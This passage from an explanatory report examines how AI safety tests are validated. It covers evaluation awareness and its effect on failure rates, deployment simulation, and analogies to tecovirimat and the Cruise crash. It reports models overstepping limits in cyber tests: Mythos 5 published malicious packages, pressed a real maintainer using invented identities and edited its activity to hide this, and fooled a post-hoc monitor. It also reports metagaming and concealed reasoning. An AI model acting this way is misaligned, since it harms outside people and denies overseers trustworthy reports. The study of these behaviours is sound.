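| Mentions an alignment test unprompted | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The direct question shows only that the transcript contained clues, because a separate copy of GPT-5.2 answered it after reading the finished transcript. The copy that did the task may not have noticed them. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

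Spontaneous mentions have the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Their rate also varies widely between tests. The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one scenario, in which GPT-5.2 could sabotage a safety evaluation and mentioned being tested 43.7% of the time. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the fifteen scheming scenarios.

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so researchers look for patterns in its activations that usually accompany this recognition. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, these patterns appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. They were clear in 6.8% of turns, but only 0.3% of turns had both clear patterns and a mention of a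 test. Someone reading only the output would therefore have missed about 96% of the turns with clear patterns. The patterns were ambiguous in another 9.4% of turns, so this method doesn't give an exact rate either.

The problem has grown with newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates but did not always say so. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer notes that the true increase may be larger, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

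### How awareness affects behaviour

Researchers can test whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by removing that recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such experiments. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research removed awareness of the test from models' reasoning, and misbehaviour increased. Anthropic suppressed the related activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved almost perfectly in tests, and its misbehaviour also increased. Altering activations can disrupt a model in other ways, so the loss of awareness may not explain the whole increase, but both experiments found an increase using different methods.

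Training can make the effect harder to see. OpenAI tested o3 in a scenario that gives the model a reason to falsify safety records. After capability training, o3 showed metagaming in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, these rates had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell whether the later training made o3 more honest or taught it to leave such reasoning out of its chain of thought.

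The effect on a test result is easy to calculate if evaluators know how often the model recognises the test. Let a be the share of tests it recognises. Then

observed failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, always behaves well on those, and fails 0.3% of all tests. All the failures then come from the 10% it doesn't recognise, so its failure rate on those is 0.3% ÷ 0.1, or 3%.

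| Share of tests recognised | Observed failure rate | Failure rate when unaware |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% | Unknown |

If the model recognises every test, it will pass them all, and the results won't show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Recognising only some of the tests still shrinks the useful sample. By the rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure would normally put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 count, and the bound rises to 3%.

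Nobody knows precisely what share of tests, a, a model recognises. For GPT-5.2 in the scheming tests, an estimate based on spontaneous mentions would put a at 26.8%, which would raise a failure rate of 0.3% only to 0.41%. An estimate based on the model's answers to the direct question would put a so close to 100% that the tests would be almost worthless. The calculation also assumes that recognised and unrecognised tests are equally tempting. High stakes often make a test easier to recognise, so the tests that a model fails to recognise may be the mild ones.

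Some evaluators have therefore stopped relying on low rates of misbehaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail scenario and two similar ones for Claude Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model with a perfect blackmail score. Anthropic explained that the model had often identified the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust them to represent real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research likewise did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra to be substantial evidence either way.

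OpenAI's tests of Astra have the same difficulty. One test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons not to treat an absence of failures as proof of reliability.

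### Misbehaving to please researchers

Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse. Baek and colleagues argue that some models misbehave in safety tests out of sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, because safety researchers seem to want examples of misbehaviour. They call this performative misalignment.

Baek and colleagues start from earlier experiments in which models behaved worse when told that nobody was monitoring them. Many researchers took this as a sign of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims whenever it is observed. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were talking to real users, then asked whether the conversation was a test. The probability of answering "evaluation" was still 15% to 55%, depending on the model and the style of the text. Text written like an AI researcher's raised it by 13 to 27 percentage points. If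 models don't believe that nobody is watching, a schemer should keep behaving well, so something else may explain the misbehaviour.

This is a reasonable challenge, but the experiments do not settle it. A model that answers "evaluation" 15% of the time may accept the cover story in most conversations. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a schemer might also act on the cover story if it considered the signs of a test unreliable.

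They also examined activations in a small model as it read examples of the disputed behaviour. Activations linked to concern about ratings rose from 0.04 to 0.07 when the text described monitoring, while those linked to fear of being caught barely changed. Each ratings figure had an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03, so the rise could be noise. Concern about ratings also fits both explanations. In one passage that triggered these activations, the model reasoned that a poor rating could lead developers to modify it, which is also a motive for scheming.

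In a final experiment, Baek and colleagues trained models to be more sycophantic. The models became better at telling researchers' writing from ordinary users', but their misbehaviour on other tests hardly increased. Baek and colleagues take this as support for their view. It could equally count against it, because if eagerness to please researchers causes misbehaviour, making models more eager should probably have made them misbehave more.

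The mere possibility of performative misalignment makes test results harder to correct. In the worked example, a model that recognised 90% of tests and failed 0.3% might have misbehaved only in the tests it recognised, in which case its failure rate when unaware would be zero. Without knowing whether awareness makes the model more or less likely to misbehave, an evaluator can conclude only that this rate lies between zero and 3%.

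### Replaying real conversations

West Virginia University's researchers avoided the laboratory by measuring cars on ordinary roads. OpenAI has developed a similar method for language models, called deployment simulation, which it described in June 2026. It replays the openings of real conversations with a new model before release:

1. The developer picks random points in recent conversations with an older model. It keeps everything up to the user's message at that point and removes the rest.
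2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developer settles on a list of behaviours and a grading method for each, measures how often each one occurs, and freezes these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

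For example, if someone spent five messages fixing a spreadsheet with GPT-5.2, the simulation might replace GPT-5.2's fifth answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. The user's messages are real, so they contain few signs of a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on three releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least 1.5 times, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the test, so its results could not show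 a change. The results were closer across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, with 20 correct predictions from the method and 16 from the existing tests.

The forecasts of exact rates were less consistent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. These are five of the twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

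| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21. It also predicted a fall when the rate actually tripled, which would have falsely reassured a developer. The 92% figure does not include this error because it covers only prohibited content such as hate and violence. Most of the error came from differences between OpenAI's simulation software and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect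 copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

The study's first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66% of the time. One reason is that many rates barely changed between the two models, which made the simple forecast hard to beat.

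The final forecasts were also not strictly made in advance. The researchers froze a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and froze a second set six weeks later, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The second set had a borderline advantage over the difficult prompts, but the first set did not clearly beat either alternative. The method is therefore promising for spotting large changes, but its advantage in forecasting exact rates still needs a test with forecasts frozen before release.

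### Dangers missing from past conversations

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in one in 35,000 replies (roughly 0.003%) would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption about the auditor is right, the search could therefore rule out new behaviours more common than that. The evidence for the assumption is a single case, in which the auditor found calculator hacking when the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

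A behaviour at half the threshold would still occur about 14 times in every million replies. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Developers could replay risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, as car testers do with importance sampling, but this works only if the records contain the danger. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to tests that deliberately look for rare failures.

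Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the systems' responses, with access to the original code and records of past responses. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own staff. A model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

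OpenAI later replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about everyday coding work. But Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the graders missed.

Outside researchers cannot see companies' private records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The replays predicted how often behaviours occurred in real use to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents than for the rest, probably because the old conversations contain little agent work. A company's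 own records could have the same problem when a model gains new abilities, since people will give it tasks and permissions that its predecessor never had.

Replays of real use are especially limited as tests for catastrophic behaviour, because the situation that would trigger it may never have occurred. Volkswagen's cars emitted excess nitrogen oxides on ordinary journeys, so anyone who measured their emissions on an ordinary road could find the problem. However, a model that would seize control only when it had a real opportunity might show no sign of this in ordinary conversations, and if no earlier model had such an opportunity, there is no record of one to replay. Developers could add an opportunity to a real conversation, but it would then be a constructed scenario, and the opportunity itself might reveal the test. Investigators can replay a genuine opportunity only after it has arisen,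 as the UK's AI Security Institute did after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during its security test.

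## When the hazard occurred after all

Sometimes an event that nobody could have staged happens anyway. Investigators can then check whether the substitute evidence was broadly right, although the event seldom exactly matches the one the tests were meant to represent.

### Tecovirimat and mpox

The FDA approved tecovirimat as a smallpox treatment in July 2018 under the Animal Rule. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, so there were no patients to study, and the smallpox virus rarely causes a human-like illness in animals. Researchers therefore tested the drug in monkeys infected with the mpox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox, both close relatives of the smallpox virus. Almost all the untreated animals died, while roughly 90% of those treated early survived. When researchers delayed treatment in monkeys until the sixth day after infection, only half survived.

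When mpox began to spread around the world in 2022, researchers could compare tecovirimat with a placebo in people who had the same virus as the monkeys. A trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo randomly assigned 597 hospital patients to the drug or the placebo. Skin lesions healed after a median of seven days with tecovirimat and eight with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. An international trial in people with a milder strain stopped assigning patients in late 2024, after an interim analysis found that the drug neither healed lesions faster nor reduced pain.

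European regulators approved tecovirimat for mpox as well as smallpox in January 2022, relying on animal studies for evidence that it worked. The trials in mpox patients were therefore close to a direct test of whether results in animals carry over to people with that disease. They showed no sign of the benefit seen in monkeys.

The check is only partial for smallpox, mainly because mpox kills far fewer people. About 1.7% of the patients in the Congolese trial died, or roughly five in each group. With so few deaths, the true death rate on tecovirimat could have been anywhere from a third of the rate on placebo to more than three times as high. The trial therefore provided almost no evidence about survival, which the animal studies had measured. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, so a trial of the same size in smallpox patients would have had about 90 deaths in the placebo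 group, enough for a good chance of detecting a one-third reduction in deaths.

The timing also differed, because some patients had been ill for more than a week before they joined the trial. The monkey studies suggest that late treatment works less well. But people in a sudden smallpox outbreak might also reach hospital late, and then the mpox trials would be the better guide. Hospital care may also have limited how much the drug could help, since the death rate in the trial was about half the 3.6% reported for mpox nationally.

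An invented example shows how far such a result should shift opinion. Suppose an official was 80% confident, from the animal evidence, that tecovirimat would save lives in smallpox. Suppose also that the chance of showing no benefit in these milder cases is 60% for a drug that works in smallpox and 95% for a useless one. The disappointing trials should lower the official's confidence to about 72%, so most of the uncertainty about smallpox remains.

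### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month. It explained in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, and would have looked like a success in a test with nobody under the car. Cruise had evidently not prepared its software for a person trapped underneath.

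Most collision tests could not have revealed this, because they end at the moment of impact. Euro NCAP's test records whether the car hits the dummy and at what speed, and Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes assessed whether the collision was avoided or made less severe. Some simulation searches would also have discarded this crash because another driver caused it. In a later analysis, Koopman criticised the assumption that pulling over is always less risky, and argued that the software needed an accurate picture of the scene after a collision.

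Cruise estimated that without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. Even if none of those miles had included such a crash, the rule of three could only have shown that such crashes were rarer than one in 1.7 million miles. One crash in 5 million miles also gives only a rough estimate of frequency, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. But the crash showed that the hazard was real, and engineers learned from the recordings what to fix.

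### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents that year in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. As usual in such tests, the safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

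| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The host removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, copied user data and deleted records | It lost access to the company's system |
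| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by accident, could not abandon the task, and entered an outside system | It used up its budget of text |

The Opus 4.7 incident happened in four runs, which makes seven runs in all. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth because that scan left out some tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

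When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) accordingly reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. It now thought that this reasoning was biased towards whatever would let the models continue, and it called their behaviour reckless.

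Several experiments led to this change. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting anything real. It acknowledged that it might be in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. At the points where the researchers varied the wording, telling the model that its answer was private raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%.

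These findings do not establish what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic also examined the model's activations for signs of unstated doubt and considered the results inconclusive. But the findings do show that the model's written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation, because the same model drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence when it had no task to finish.

### Changing the evidence in a replay

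After an accident, investigators can alter the real record to test which facts affected the model's behaviour. They cut the record just before a harmful step, change one fact, and let the model continue while another model simulates the responses of outside systems. If the first model then behaves differently, the changed fact probably mattered. Anthropic did this many times for each of the first three incidents.

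| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which it acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
| | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

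At this point in the record, the stronger signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they did not stop it from publishing the package by the original route. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet did that, and even then Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

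Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so its behaviour changed in response to evidence about permission but not evidence about whether the company was real. The harmful actions in the two incidents look alike, so a developer who saw only those actions might have tried to fix both faults in the same way.

The internal research model stopped by itself in the real run, but that outcome was lucky. When researchers replayed its record from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still have been going after 100 actions in 57% of cases. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

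Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the same message came three turns earlier. A short test that states the rules just before a chance to break them could therefore make a model look much more obedient than it would be over hours of work.

Anthropic also used the records to check its safeguards. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews an agent's work afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor, which was meant to be a second line of defence, could therefore fail for the same reason as the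 model.

### What the audits had missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Its system cards had described milder examples, such as a model justifying price-fixing in a simulated business. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. As in the Cruise crash, the danger came from an untested combination of ordinary features.

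Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and included tasks designed to teach appropriate limits in only one. For example, it made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse in alignment tests. This was an early sign of trouble, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

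The tests had measured a difference in the right direction but could not distinguish it from noise. That is a smaller failure than measuring nothing, and more runs might have helped. But extra runs would not have exposed the most serious behaviour unless some of them had included the missing combination.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

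In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. In some runs, an error in the instructions had made the exercise seem impossible to complete without going beyond the permitted targets. This error cannot fully explain the behavior, because the model acted the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

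In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the serious case, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, so the researchers could add information to the summary as though the model had learned it earlier. They wrote up to 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

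After about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, this suggests it would stop less than about 12% of the time. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

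This is unusually direct support for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that questionnaires do not predict what agents do. The same model, given the same information, gave an acceptable answer and then acted against it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacks that they said would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5).

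The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers use. Another was that dates on the network were in 2026, which was the correct year. Ordinary mistakes would probably support both conclusions, but the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the maintainer being real. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to the details of its training.

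Both sets of replays are poor evidence of how often a model would start acting harmfully, because the replayed record already contains a plan and often some harmful steps. Tests in which a model continues another model's sabotage have the same limitation.

### Why newer models did better

To study how such behaviour begins, Anthropic and the institute each built simulated exercises that a model had to start for itself. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone with a false identity or breaking into an outside system. The institute used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

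| Model | Anthropic's test: any severely harmful action | Institute's test: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

The fall from roughly 80% to 30% in Anthropic's test mostly returned the newer models to the earlier range after one very bad result. The four models before Mythos 5 had rates between 21% and 39%. In the institute's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better than Opus 4.8, even though many of Opus 4.8's runs ended early because it ran out of room for text.

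Anthropic's preferred explanation is better training. It has removed or repaired many training tasks that rewarded models for breaking rules, and has added more that reward them for stopping. One experiment gives some support for this. Researchers went back to a point midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from there on a wider range of tasks about limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The newer models also did better outside cybersecurity. In simulated programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

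The other explanation is that the newer models are better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers are therefore not confident that training caused the improvement.

Evaluation awareness could easily explain part of the improvement, but it could explain all of it only if the models recognised almost every run as a test of their conduct. Suppose Opus 5 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, and attacked in 60% of the runs it did not recognise as tests and in none of the others. By the formula for evaluation awareness, it would have to recognise more than 98% of the runs to bring its overall rate down to 1%. Under the same assumptions, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5%. Such high rates are possible if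 the models often recognised a test without saying so.

Two further experiments could separate the two explanations. Researchers could suppress the activations linked to recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and run the exercises again. A large rise in attacks would suggest that test awareness was the reason, provided the change did not disrupt the model in other ways. They could also measure how often tests are recognised by the two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first half of their training. If the version with more training on limits behaved better without recognising more tests, awareness could not explain the difference.

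The most convincing comparison would be of how the models behave during real work. Anthropic now monitors nearly all its internal use of AI agents, and attempts to exceed permission there are similar to near misses on the road. If newer models made many fewer such attempts than Mythos 5 on comparable work, it would be hard to attribute their good results to recognising tests. The monitor would have to judge actions without relying on the models' explanations, or the error that hid Mythos 5's behaviour could recur.

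### Simulations with GPT-6 Astra

The institute first used its new exercise on GPT-6 Astra, before the model's public release and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Every system and person the model dealt with was simulated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues' *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The newer models did worse in this exercise, so there is no general trend towards safety. The figures in the table above come from the institute's later report.

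Some of the behaviour seemed to depend on unclear rules. The standard instructions listed the permitted parts of the network but did not explicitly forbid the rest. The researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, and tested it in the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often. This reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. However, a model that still breaks an explicit rule in 8% of runs is not safe to leave unsupervised where it could carry out such an attack.

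In 82% of these runs, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action. It always received the same automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no person had written the message. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better conduct, but it is not a safeguard if the model treats any reply as approval.

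These results are hard to interpret because Astra usually knew that its surroundings were artificial. In the later report, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Believing that nothing is real differs from recognising a test of conduct, and probably biases the results in the opposite direction. A model that thinks evaluators are judging its behaviour may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nothing is real may act with less restraint. Souly and colleagues accept that this belief may have caused some of Astra's attacks.

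The real incidents are a reason not to dismiss the results on that ground. Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real work inside the company. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes do so when the consequences are real. The simulations cannot show how often this would happen, because Astra might need much stronger evidence of a simulation before it acted the same way on the real internet.

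### From incidents to rates

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, a failure rate of 21%. The usual calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 10% to 36%, but it is valid only if the runs were independent. One agent had left messages and accounts online for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run could make others more likely. The 21% figure also applies only to a hard exercise with open internet access and no safeguards against cyberattacks.

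Anthropic's search has the opposite problem. It found seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts offered no opportunity to attack an outside system. The relevant denominator is the number of runs where a model had a difficult security task, an unexpected connection to the internet and no permitted way to succeed. The rate would be 7% if there were 100 such runs and 0.07% if there were 10,000.

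The simulations do not provide the missing rate either. Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs in Anthropic's exercise but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of the institute's, although both teams were imitating the same kind of incident. Part of the gap exists because the teams counted different outcomes. Anthropic also warns that its simulator tries to provoke misconduct, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Such figures are more reliable for comparing models within one exercise than for predicting their behavior elsewhere.

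Even a few cases are enough to answer the criticism that such misconduct happens only in invented scenarios, since the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was real. It is still uncertain how much the incidents reveal about a model that might try to take control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases, and the institute likewise concluded that its agents had acted to complete their task. The incidents are therefore a partial check on the tests for catastrophic behaviour, much as mpox was a partial check on the tests of a smallpox drug.

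Anthropic has since added the exercise to its standard pre-release testing and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it. Later models may learn from that transcript or from training tasks based on it, which would make a good score on the exercise less informative.

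## Arguments from mechanism

Engineers can calculate the load that would bring down a bridge without bringing it down, because they know how steel behaves and how the bridge carries weight. Knowing how a system works can also support line 2 of the argument from a proxy, because a result should carry over if the same process produces it in both the test and target situations. Under the Animal Rule, the FDA needs an account of this kind before it relies on animal studies. It is difficult to show that the process is the same when nobody can observe it in the target situation.

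### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Suppose researchers test a chemical on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. The result is useful only if rats resemble people in the ways that matter. But to know this, the researchers seem to need to know how the chemical acts in people, in which case they would not need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms* pairs it with the problem that animals and people always differ in some ways that affect the result, so the inference has to hold despite those differences.

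Steel's reply is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal stage by stage, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. They can skip an early stage if any difference there would show up at a later one.

One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver converts aflatoxin into a chemical that damages DNA, and enzymes neutralise some of this chemical before it does harm. Mice neutralise it much better than rats, and people are more like rats in this respect. Rats are therefore the better guide to the risk in people, and researchers can establish this without first knowing how many people aflatoxin kills.

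An argument from mechanism depends on choosing the right stages of the mechanism to compare. TeGenero compared the target of its antibody TGN1412 in macaques and humans but missed that the cells carrying the target differed between the two species.

Another objection is that the method works better for explaining an effect than for predicting one. Khosrowi (2021), who builds on Steel's circle, argues that some kinds of extrapolation are much harder than others. People had been eating mouldy grain for centuries, so researchers could look for the later stages of aflatoxin damage in human bodies. If nobody has been exposed to a hazard, the later stages have not happened, so researchers cannot compare them.

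### From adults to children

Medicines regulators compare mechanisms in this way when they decide how much of the evidence from adults they can apply to children. They share a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug development. The European edition, EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), took effect in January 2025. Companies can usually test drugs on children, but the guideline is meant to spare children unnecessary trials.

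The company compares adults and children on the disease, the way the body handles the drug, and the response to treatment. A difference in any one of these can be decisive. For example, a drug that acts only on a receptor babies lack for their first six months will not work in babies that young, however well it works in adults. The disease may also be similar in only some patients. Heart failure mostly has different causes in adults and children, but the form caused by dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar in both.

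The guideline treats similarity as a continuum, whereas regulators used to treat it as a yes-or-no question and sort extrapolation into full, partial or none. When the evidence for similarity is strong, as it is for some types of epilepsy, a company may only need to find the dose that gives children the blood levels that work in adults. When similarity is doubtful, the company may need to run a randomised trial in children.

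Statisticians can express the degree of similarity between adults and children as a weight on the adult data. In an invented example, a drug raises the share of seizure-free patients by 30 percentage points in a large adult trial (standard error 4) and by 18 points in a small trial in children (standard error 12).

| Weight given to the adult trial | Estimated benefit in children (points) | 95% interval |
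|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | −6 to 42 |
| 10% | 24 | 7 to 41 |
| 100% | 29 | 21 to 36 |

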